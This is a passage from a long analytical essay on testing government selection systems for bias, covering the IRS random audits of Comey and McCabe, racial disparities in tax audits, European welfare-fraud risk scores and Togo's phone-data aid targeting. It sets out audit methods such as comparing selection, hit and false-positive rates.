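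The audits were part of the National Research Program, which checks randomly chosen returns to measure unpaid tax and update the formulas that select ordinary audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *Were FBI Directors Comey and McCabe Targeted for IRS Audits?* cites *Times* figures that the IRS picked 5,000 of 153 million returns for 2017, or 1 in 30,600. Hot Air (2022), a conservative blog, quotes figures of about 8,000 of 154 million for 2019, or 1 in 19,250.

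Multiplying the two gives 1 in 589 million, the chance that the lottery would pick Comey in the first year and McCabe in the second. The reverse order would have been just as striking. If each man could be picked in either year, the chance is about 1 in 140 million. The *Times* put it at 1 in 82 million.

These figures assume that every return had the same chance of selection, but the IRS divides taxpayers into classes and samples some much more heavily, as former officials explained in Tax Notes' *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits* (2022). Michigan Public (2022) quotes a tax specialist who traces most unpaid tax to income such as rents, self-employment and book royalties. Comey and McCabe both wrote memoirs in this period. For the most heavily sampled class, the odds of selection were 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019, according to Law & Crime's *IRS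 Watchdog Clears Ex-Commissioner of Impropriety in 'Random' Audits of Trump Foes*. If both men were in that class, the chance that each would be selected at least once in those two years was about 1 in 6,800.

This is still the chance for two men who were singled out after the audits. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *How Unlikely Is It That the Audits of Comey and McCabe Were a Coincidence?*, described the puzzle as asking how probable something that has already happened in our universe would be in another. Trump had many prominent opponents, and an audit of any two of them might have made the news. The table assumes there were 50.

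| Chance of selection | Comey and McCabe | At least two of 50 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every taxpayer | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 114,000 |
| A tenth of the top class's odds | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 570 |
| The top class's odds | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 8 |

The bottom right figure overstates the chance of a coincidence, because few groups of 50 people would all be in the top class, and a director and his own deputy make a more suspicious pair than two strangers. But reasonable assumptions still change the odds from one in many millions to something unremarkable. The odds were a good reason to investigate, but they did not prove targeting.

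### What the inspector general could check

A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so an auditor who has the seed, the program and the list of returns can rerun the draw and should get the same names. TIGTA found that the IRS had drawn its original samples of more than 10,900 returns properly, and Federal Times (2022) quotes TIGTA's conclusion that the programs "worked as designed". An outside contractor also replicated the process and confirmed that it was random, according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*. Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner whom Trump had appointed, denied any involvement. His term began about eight months after the selection of 2017 returns.

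The audit also found a weakness in how the IRS cut its sample to 4,000 returns for the two years together, which it did because it could not afford to examine all the returns it had drawn. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka (2022) reports that staff departed from the established procedure and did not record the new seeds before making this cut. Someone could therefore have tried several seeds and kept one that left a chosen person in the sample. Rerunning the draw with that seed would not reveal this, because it would produce the same list. TIGTA found no sign that anyone had done this, but it did find a programming error, apparently dating from 2010, that had impaired the random selection.

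The weakness is too small to explain the whole coincidence, because no seed at this stage could have added a person whom the original draw had missed. If the IRS kept 4,000 of 10,900 returns, each had about a 37% chance of staying in, and two returns had about a 1 in 7 chance of both staying in. Someone rigging this stage could therefore have kept both by trying a handful of seeds.

### A lottery that outsiders could check

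The public had to trust TIGTA because the IRS cannot publish taxpayers' names. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a technical blog post written in response to the *Times* story, sketches a draw that anyone could verify. The agency first publishes the numbered list and the selection program. The seed then comes from a source that nobody involved controls, such as a later lottery result or public dice rolls. The list must be published first because an official who already knew the seed could rearrange it to give an enemy a number that would be selected.

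Hiding the names is harder. Scrambling each social security number with a public formula fails, because there are only a billion possible numbers and a computer can scramble them all and look for matches. Adding a secret value to each entry stops this, but then the agency could enter one person a thousand times under different secrets without outsiders noticing. The blog post recommends a verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool that gives each taxpayer exactly one code. Only the agency can calculate the code, but it can prove to an audited person that the code is theirs. People in heavily sampled classes would get several numbered entries.

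This design would stop an agency from adding an opponent to the sample, but an inspector would still have to check that the agency had not left a friend off the list or skipped the audit of someone who was selected. The blog's author also warns that no one else had analysed the scheme.

### Race in audits that ignore race

Most audits are not random. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS has long used an algorithm to predict which taxpayers misreport. The IRS conducts most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- to moderate-income workers, cheaply by mail. The IRS does not record race, and the algorithm does not use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) still estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as everyone else.

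The researchers used names and addresses to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 taxpayers each, 80% of the first and 20% of the second are Black, and the IRS audits 100 people in the first and 70 in the second. Nobody knows which individuals are Black, but there are two simple ways to estimate the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers.

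In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 taxpayers. The first is 80% Black and has 100 audits, and the second is 20% Black and has 70. An analyst can count 80% of the audits in the first and 20% of those in the second as audits of Black taxpayers. This gives 94 audits among 10,000 Black taxpayers and 76 among 10,000 others, a gap of 0.18 percentage points. Alternatively, the analyst can draw a line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extend it to an entirely Black neighbourhood and one with no Black residents. The rates there would be 1.1% and 0.6%, a gap of 0.5 points.

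The first method is exact if neighbours of different races face the same audit rate, and the second is exact if people of the same race face the same rate wherever they live. The true gap lies between the two estimates if, on average, the IRS audits Black residents at least as often as their non-Black neighbours, and audits people of the same race at least as often in areas with more Black residents as in areas with fewer. Economists call this partial identification because it gives a range instead of a single number.

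Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, reports that the study's estimates of the gap in audit rates range from 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Combined with the ratios, this implies audit rates of roughly 1.2% to 1.6% for Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% for others. Much of the disparity comes from the EITC. According to Fortune (2024), Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of EITC audits, so Black claimants were about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

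### The goal of the model

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two returns. The first claims a credit for a child who may not live with the claimant. It has an 80% chance of being wrong, and correcting it would recover $3,000 of credit. The second probably leaves out business income. It has a 60% chance of being wrong, and correcting it would recover $7,000, of which $1,000 is credit. The IRS would pick the first return if it wanted to minimize fruitless audits or recover the most overpaid credit. It would pick the second if it wanted to recover the most tax, because that audit would recover $4,200 on average, compared with $2,400 for the first.

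Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection under different goals. Choosing the audits that found the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but aiming for fewer fruitless audits or for overclaimed credits tended to raise those rates. Among EITC claimants, the disparity came largely from the decision to look for overclaimed credits. If the IRS had aimed at total unpaid tax with the same number of EITC audits, it would have examined business income more often and claims for dependent children less often. It would have audited a smaller share of Black taxpayers and found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

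An official can therefore produce a large gap between groups by choosing a goal that looks technical, much as Ghana's governments could by choosing the weights in a formula. There is no evidence that anyone at the IRS chose this goal because of race. According to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), auditors and Congress had pushed the IRS to examine more EITC claims because they were worried about improper payments.

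The commissioner, Daniel Werfel, confirmed the disparity in 2023. The IRS changed how its risk score uses information about where children live, began testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns and sharply cut the number of these audits. The cut means fewer Black taxpayers face an audit, but it does not by itself make selection among claimants more even. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a later inspector general's review, found that the IRS had no results yet from its efforts and still had to define its process for reducing the disparity.

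### From race to party

The same method could test whether audits fall more heavily on one party's voters. About 30 states record voters' party registration, and an analyst could match their voter files to tax returns by name and address. In other states, the analyst could use precinct results to estimate the probability that each taxpayer supports a party.

Precinct results alone are a poor guide. In the method used for race, the lower estimate divided by the upper one equals

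Var(b) / (m × (1 − m))

where b is the probability assigned to each taxpayer, Var(b) measures how widely it varies, and m is its average. With neighbourhoods that split 80–20 and 20–80, the ratio is 0.36, which gives the range from 0.18 to 0.5 points. If the precincts split only 60–40 and 40–60, the ratio falls to 0.04. An upper estimate of 0.5 points would then come with a lower one of 0.02, which is close to no answer at all. Precinct results also leave out taxpayers who do not vote.

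Party registration is more precise but does not always match how people vote. If a tenth of each party's registered members support the other party, a true gap of 0.5 points will appear as 0.4. Many voters register with no party, and their audits would need a separate estimate.

Party is related to the things that trigger audits. If business owners lean towards one party and the IRS audits business income more often, audit rates will differ between the parties' supporters without any political motive. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar kinds of income, and by checking whether the gap changes with the presidency. A gap that stays the same under both parties probably comes from the model, while one that reverses soon after each change of president would be much harder to explain without political targeting.

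Matching voter files to tax returns would create the kind of record that made Maisanta dangerous. An inspector general could match the files once, publish only totals and destroy the matched file.

### Do audits of one group find less?

The hit rate is the share of audits that find an error. If audits of opposition voters find errors less often than audits of government supporters, the agency may be auditing opponents on weaker suspicion. This comparison is popular because it needs only the results of completed audits, but it can suggest bias against the wrong group.

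In the table, the IRS knows each return's chance of containing an error. A fair agency audits every return above 50%, while a biased agency lowers the cutoff to 40% for political opponents only.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with a 90% chance of error | 100 | 0 |
| Returns with a 55% chance of error | 100 | 200 |
| Returns with a 42% chance of error | 100 | 100 |
| Hit rate, fair agency | 73% | 55% |
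| Hit rate, biased agency | 62% | 55% |

Audits of opponents find more errors even when the agency is biased against them, because some opponents have very suspicious returns that raise the average. An analyst using the hit-rate test would wrongly conclude that the IRS was too hard on supporters. The useful comparison is between the weakest cases the agency audited in each group, here 42% for opponents and 55% for supporters. That requires the risk scores, which only someone with access to the system can see. European welfare agencies' fraud scores present the same difficulty.

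The hit rate also depends on what counts as an error. A claimant who never answers a postal audit usually loses the credit, so the audit counts as a hit even if the claim was correct. An agency that tries to maximise its hit rate can also widen the gap between groups, as Elzayn and colleagues found for race.

Random audits avoid these problems because the IRS selects taxpayers without needing to suspect them of misreporting. The results show how often each group misreports, and analysts can use them to estimate what a different selection rule would have found. The programme that audited Comey and McCabe is therefore one of the best tools for detecting bias in the other audit programmes, provided that nobody has manipulated its lottery.

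### Political direction since 2025

Since 1998 it has been a federal crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the inspector general. In May 2025 Trump announced on his social network that the government would take away Harvard University's tax-exempt status. The post does not settle whether he made a request under this law, but it is direct evidence that he wanted Harvard to lose its exemption.

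On 25 September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on political violence. It told the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances such violence, and to refer offenders to the Justice Department. Financing violence is a legitimate ground for investigation, but the memorandum also lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads in the violence. If IRS staff turned these phrases into search terms, they would be selecting groups by their opinions, as the Cincinnati office did in 2011. An inspector could ask for the terms and the cases they flagged, search the same organisations for equivalent right-wing terms, and compare how often each search found organisations financing violence.

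The IRS also lost a large part of its staff in 2025. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology and AI could help maintain tax collection. Replacing keyword searches with a trained model would make political bias harder to spot, because there would be no list of words to leak. To test such a model, an inspector would need the goal it was trained for, every version the IRS used, and a record of which version selected each return.

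## European welfare-fraud scoring: what auditors with access could test

Outsiders rarely see tax agencies' risk scores, but in several European countries journalists, campaigners and regulators have obtained parts of the systems that score benefit recipients, often after long refusals. Some got the model and others the results of fraud investigations, but few got both. None looked for political bias, though most of their tests would also work for that.

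### From a score to a home visit

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed it in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city trained the model on past investigations that officials had labelled as fraud or no fraud. It had 500 small decision trees of up to nine questions each, built with a boosting method like the one behind Colombia's current poverty score, and scaled their combined result to a score between 0 and 1. The model used 315 items of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

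Officials ranked all recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 from the top of the list in an average year. Some recipients only had to show documents such as bank statements, but inspectors visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a simpler method, logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) publishes the weights as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a household with a 10% chance of a large overpayment has odds of 1 to 9. In one of CNAF's two current models, having a child who is a student multiplies the odds by 1.5, having a child over 19 multiplies them by another 1.5, and receiving more than €250 a month of the benefit for low-paid workers multiplies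 them by 2.7. Together, these characteristics raise the odds about sixfold and the household's chance of a large overpayment from 10% to 40%.

CNAF scores every household each month, and its inspectors work from a list with the highest scores first. In 2024 this list led to 166,000 checks, which made up under 1% of all CNAF's checks, most of which are automatic, but 46% of those that inspectors made in person.

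### Two rates to compare

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags for investigation. The false-positive rate is the share it flags of group members who made no error. The table shows both rates for invented counts.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made an error | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, had made an error | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, had made no error | 60 | 30 |
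| Selection rate | 12% | 6% |
| False-positive rate | 7.5% (60 of 800) | 3.3% (30 of 900) |

The hit rate is 50% in both groups, so the agency can say that a flag means the same for everyone. But people born abroad who did nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to face an investigation as equally innocent people born in the country. The rates are linked:

false-positive rate = s × (1 − h) / (1 − e)

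where s is the selection rate, h is the hit rate and e is the share of the group that made an error. With equal hit rates, the agency could equalise the false-positive rates only by flagging people born abroad slightly less often than others. It would then catch a much smaller share of the errors in the group that makes more of them.

Scores are enough to calculate selection rates. False-positive rates also require the results of investigations, including some of randomly chosen people.

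| Audit | Model | Results of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Regulator could demand it | Regulator could demand them |
| Rotterdam | Yes | No |
| Sweden | No | Yes, for 2017 |
| France | Code | No |
| Amsterdam | Yes | Totals by group |

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters and made them repay large sums, as the public learned in 2019. Officials had used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate. The data protection authority could demand the tax authority's records, a power that journalists lack. It applied a legal test of whether officials had any need to use applicants' nationality. In 2020 it found that they had used it unlawfully, including as a risk indicator, and the next year it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

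A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public, and the government resigned in January 2021, weeks after the committee's report. By then, ministers had promised wronged parents €30,000 each, and the tax authority had abandoned the model. The finding on nationality required no comparison of rates, but it does not show how many investigations the variable caused. Braun and colleagues say the extent of the model's role is still unclear.

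### Replaying Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam gave the journalists its model file after a year of negotiation, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). It refused to share the training data and sent charts of the data instead. The journalists then found the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

The auditors ran two tests, counting the top tenth of scores as high risk. The first compared selection rates in the real records. The second rescored altered copies of those records. To test for sex, they made two copies, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else changed, so the difference between the two sets of scores is the effect of sex alone.

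The results for parents show why both tests are useful. In the real records, parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of everyone scored. In the replay, having one child raised their share of that group by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the high-risk group. Language had a larger effect, with the model flagging 2.2 times as many people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to fluent. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the high-risk group as a single Dutch man.

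Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels on privacy grounds, so Braun and colleagues could not calculate false-positive rates or rule out that some of the groups the model flagged more often did make more errors. But the city had weak evidence for its strongest variable, age. Its training set had 52 people under 27, while a representative one would have had about 880. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection.

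Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results, WIRED reports. The city accepted the journalists' findings and said it had changed the variables four times before giving up. After criticism, it decided that it could not justify using Dutch-language skills because they were too close a proxy for a migrant background. The model's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but nobody had used it.

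### Sweden's investigation results

In Sweden, the journalists had investigation results but not the model. The Social Insurance Agency refused their requests for three years, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. The journalists got the data from the agency's supervisor, ISF, which had used them for a critical report in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017 into a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

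Like the IRS's random audits, the randomly selected cases show how often each group makes errors, which makes it possible to calculate false-positive rates. The table shows how much higher each rate was for one group than for its comparison group.

| Group | Selection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Foreign background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No university degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times |
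| Income below the median | 3 times | Over 3 times |

Women had made no more errors than men in the random sample, so errors cannot explain why the model selected them more often. The evidence is less clear for people with a foreign background, because the model's hit rate was 1.2 times higher for them than for people with a Swedish background. An auditor who looked only at hit rates would have concluded that the model was biased against people with a Swedish background. The model selected few applicants overall, about five in every 1,000, with roughly six per 1,000 women and four per 1,000 men.

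The agency designed its own fairness check. A group fails if its share of flagged cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of investigations could fall to just above 22%, or about one man for every 3.5 women, and the agency would still pass.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that wrongful selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the agency stopped using the model that summer, and that IMY therefore closed the case without judging whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends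 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had stopped to assess compliance with the European Union's AI Act. It added that employers now send it absence data, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

### France's published code

CNAF has scored recipients since 2010. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) reports that La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained versions of the source code in 2023. The code shows which characteristics raise a score and by how much. According to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale, the code's coefficients ranged from −0.81 to +0.89. In a logistic model, a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds by 2.4.

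Campaigners could not tell from the code how many people have each characteristic, so they needed other evidence of who received the highest scores. They found it in an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which covers all recipients in 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), people on minimum income and families receiving a disabled child's allowance were among those over-represented in the top 5% of scores.

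In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Part of CNAF's defence is that inspectors make the decisions. But figures from its own filing, cited in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, show that inspectors checked people with higher scores more often. Within a year, they had checked 28% of people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 63% of those above 0.9. These figures include some kinds of check that did not depend on the score.

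CNAF also argues that any system for finding overpayments of means-tested benefits will reach poorer households more often. It says random selection would put more pressure on households with no income at all, which have less to misreport. The argument is reasonable, and CNAF could support it with false-positive rates. It trained the new model on 12,000 randomly chosen files, so it knows which of those households had overpayments, regardless of their score.

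The Defender of Rights, France's equality watchdog, concluded in October 2025 that CNAF had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was necessary. The campaigners argue that under French law, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the agency has to prove that it has a justification. CNAF disputes that this rule applies to the case. It introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code, but in February, with the case pending, the campaigners were still asking for the previous model's code.

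### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried from the start to make its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, fair. The model screened new welfare applications using 15 variables, which did not include sex, nationality or origin. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025 alongside reports by MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the model's development and live pilot.

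| First version of the model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 26% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 33% | 40% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and against Dutch applicants by the third. The figures imply that caseworkers considered about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones worth investigating. When these rates differ between groups, no ordinary model is unbiased by every measure.

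The city chose a fourth measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had deserved investigation and more weight to those in which they had not. On test data, most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared.

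In the pilot, from June to August 2023, bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. A model can therefore pass a fairness test on past applicants and fail it on new ones. The pilot also led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. The city abandoned the project that November.

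Amsterdam could not legally hand over applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals. They had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the arrangement gave them both the model and the outcomes without disclosing anyone's file.

### Why no one tested for party

Dutch and French discrimination law both cover political opinion, but CNAF plans to monitor only seven of the 26 prohibited grounds it counts, those it considers relevant to its data: family situation, sex, nationality, place of residence, economic situation, age and disability. The agencies record sex and income because benefits depend on them or because every file includes them. They do not record votes, so their records alone cannot be used to compare selection rates by party.

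The audits also followed public complaints, which came from migrants, mothers and poor people. The subtitle of Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers nine countries, calls risk profiling a "smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality". People had accused the IRS of pursuing opposition voters, but no one had publicly accused these agencies of it. Coalition governments also make a political motive harder to define, because a neighbourhood may support one governing party and reject another.

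The absence of an accusation is not evidence that the models were politically neutral. It means only that nobody has checked.

### How a score can follow the electoral map

Rotterdam's model had over a dozen variables on where and how people lived. The journalists found that a man who shared a home in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background, received a higher risk score than one who lived alone in a district with fewer migrants. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities also used an older scorecard that counted living in a low-income neighbourhood as a sign of risk, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Neighbourhoods often vote differently, so variables like these can indirectly reflect how people vote.

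A model can still flag people in opposition areas more often after addresses are removed from its data. Suppose a city has an eastern and a western district with 5,000 recipients each, and its model flags for investigation 12% of people with poor language skills and 6% of everyone else. If 40% of recipients in the east and 10% in the west have poor language skills, the model flags 420 people in the east and 330 in the west. If the east votes for the opposition, 27% more people are flagged in the opposition's district. Family variables can have the same effect, because large families, students and single parents are also spread unevenly across districts.

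Officials' decisions outside the model can also make location affect who gets checked. Rotterdam's training data included themed investigations, which could cover a group such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Whoever chose the neighbourhood influenced what the model learned about the people there. CNAF dropped addresses from its new model because no benefit rule justified using them. But its inspectors still plan home visits to save travel, so a household could face a check because it lives near another one with a high score. La Quadrature du Net also points out that the score at which a check becomes likely varies between local offices.

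### Testing with precinct results

FEMA could compare skipped homes with precinct election results, and an auditor could do the same with risk scores. The welfare agency would use addresses to count the recipients, flagged cases and confirmed errors in each precinct, and give the auditor only these totals. The auditor would then add each precinct's vote share for the governing parties, so the data would include no individual's vote. Precinct results are a poor guide to an individual taxpayer's party, but here the suspicion is that the system targets places, which precinct results describe directly.

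The auditor should decide which parties count as the incumbent before seeing the totals, then compare precincts with similar incomes and mixes of benefits. If opposition precincts still have higher selection rates, random checks can show whether those precincts also have more errors. Past investigations are a poor substitute for random checks because officials may have searched some neighbourhoods harder than others.

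If the invented city had chosen its 750 investigations by neutral lottery, the districts would differ by more than about 50 cases only one time in twenty, so the gap of 90 is unlikely to be chance. An auditor could then find the cause with a replay that gives everyone the same language skills, which would make the gap disappear. The auditor would still need to check whether poor language skills predict errors in a random sample. If they do, the gap has an innocent explanation, though the city might still want to reduce it. If they do not, the auditor should ask who added the variable and when.

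Voting rules affect how well polling-station results represent the people who live nearby. Dutch voters can use any polling station in their municipality, so a station beside a railway line may mostly record commuters. Auditors in the Netherlands should therefore combine stations into whole districts. French voters have an assigned station, so its results represent local voters more reliably. Many benefit recipients do not vote or are foreign nationals who cannot vote in national elections, so the results reflect their neighbours' politics better than their own. That would not matter to an incumbent who wanted to punish a neighbourhood, but it weakens any claim about the politics of the people investigated.

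CNAF has promised most of what this test requires. It plans to measure which groups are over-represented in its checks, including by place of residence, and to compare the model's selections with random selection. An outsider could add the election results if CNAF published the figures by area.

### Privacy law, the AI Act and audit offices

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives political opinions special protection, as it does ethnic origin and health. Agencies may process such data only under narrow exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. An auditor should therefore join precinct vote shares only to precinct totals, not to individual files, and should merge precincts with very few recipients so that a total can't identify a person.

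The same law gives recipients a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In the French case, the campaigners say that calculating the score is itself such a decision, while CNAF says that the inspector decides. Minutes from CNAF's ethics committee record a warning that a court could treat the process as automated, even with a human involved, if the score proves decisive.

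The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, as high-risk. Their operators will have to keep logs, ensure human oversight and, before using a system, assess its effects on fundamental rights. An agency could argue that this definition excludes scores used only to select cases for investigation. The act would also let developers process sensitive data, in principle including political opinions, where strictly necessary to detect bias.

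The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems they were already using. An old model could therefore run for years before the duties apply to it, although Sweden's agency withdrew its model early.

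Public registers help auditors find out which systems exist. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists it as out of use and names three assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights, which an auditor can request by name. But the entry leaves the start date blank, and that date matters in a test for political targeting because it shows who was in power when the model began.

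National audit offices are best placed to test these systems because they can usually demand records that agencies refuse to journalists. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have published a joint guide to auditing machine learning. It covers data quality, whether auditors can reproduce the model, and whether its performance differs between groups. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2022 that six of the nine government algorithms it examined failed its basic requirements. Auditors could also compare groups of precincts by election results without new legal powers, as long as they use vote totals.

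Auditors would need larger random samples than some agencies collect. Sweden's 1,047 random cases average fewer than four in each of its 290 municipalities. Auditors who split the cases into halves by how municipalities voted could reliably detect a difference in error rates only if it exceeded about five percentage points. With CNAF's 12,000 random files, that threshold would fall to about 1.4 points.

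## Togo's emergency payments: choosing recipients from satellite and phone data

European welfare agencies used scores to decide whom to investigate, but in 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used them to decide who would receive emergency payments. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth.

### Ranking places, then people

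Togo launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language, in April 2020, a month after its first Covid-19 cases. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. The first phase covered informal workers around Lomé, the capital, where lockdown had stopped many people from working. Applicants registered by phone with their voter ID, and the government looked up their home and occupation on the voter roll. About 510,000 people received roughly $20 a month by mobile money.

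The government ran the second phase with the charity GiveDirectly, for the rural poor. Aiken's team started with a public map of wealth estimates, made from satellite images, for every 2.4 km square of the country. They averaged the estimates within each of the 397 cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and the government made the 100 poorest cantons eligible.

They then ranked the people in those cantons. In September 2020 the state statistics institute phoned 8,915 subscribers to ask about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's daily consumption with a proxy-means test, the kind of test Colombia used. They trained a model to predict these estimates from about a thousand features of phone company records, such as night-time calls, mobile data use and the share of calls made in each of Togo's 40 prefectures. The model estimated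 the consumption of every other subscriber from phone records alone.

People qualified if their estimate was below $1.29 a day, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments. The government paid a randomly chosen 56% of eligible people with established SIM cards at once and the rest in May 2021. The researchers wanted the lottery to create a comparison group, but it also prevented officials from choosing who was paid first.

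### How many of the poorest it reached

The second phase had money for 29% of the people who registered. Aiken and colleagues therefore asked what share of the poorest 29% each method would have selected.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Lowest phone spending | 32% | 40% |
| Poorest prefectures | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
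| Informal workers (first phase's rule) | 22% | 24% |
| Farm workers | 41% | 52% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |
| Proxy-means test in person | Not tested | 63% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it still missed 53% of the poorest people. These figures cover only people with phones. The informal-worker rule was worse than a lottery at finding the poorest. It was meant to help people whose work had stopped, which was a defensible goal, but it meant that the first payments went to the capital.

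The team also checked whether the model's errors affected some groups more than others. They compared people's predicted and true poverty ranks by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. The model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and it produced no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, though small differences in accuracy remained. Choosing whole areas produced the largest gaps between groups.

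The team did not check for differences by political party. Where voting follows ethnic lines, the ethnicity check is a partial substitute. But the team had to run its checks on the 2018 and 2019 national survey, because the 2020 phone survey had not recorded all the traits, so they tested a hypothetical national programme rather than the one that paid people.

### What later studies found

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 5,000 households in Bangladesh to compare three ways of choosing the 22,000 poorest households for $300 transfers. Proxy-means tests were more accurate than phone records or nominations by neighbours. Phone records were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen, and the study estimates that they would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes.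 The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that in Afghanistan, phone records combined with survey answers identified the poorest households better than phone records alone.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) repeats the phone method in four countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi's cities and 0.20 in one rural Afghan province. For food security, the correlation was at most 0.17. This is a serious weakness in an emergency, when the people in need may be those who have just lost their income. Models for the whole of Togo or Côte d'Ivoire were more accurate than models for only the country's cities or only its countryside.

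*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) studied maps of ten countries and found that much of their accuracy came from telling cities apart from countryside. The maps ranked rural areas as poorer than they were in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, and as richer than they were in Colombia, India, Kenya and Mexico. Cities and countryside often vote differently, so these errors can favour one party's voters without anyone intending it.

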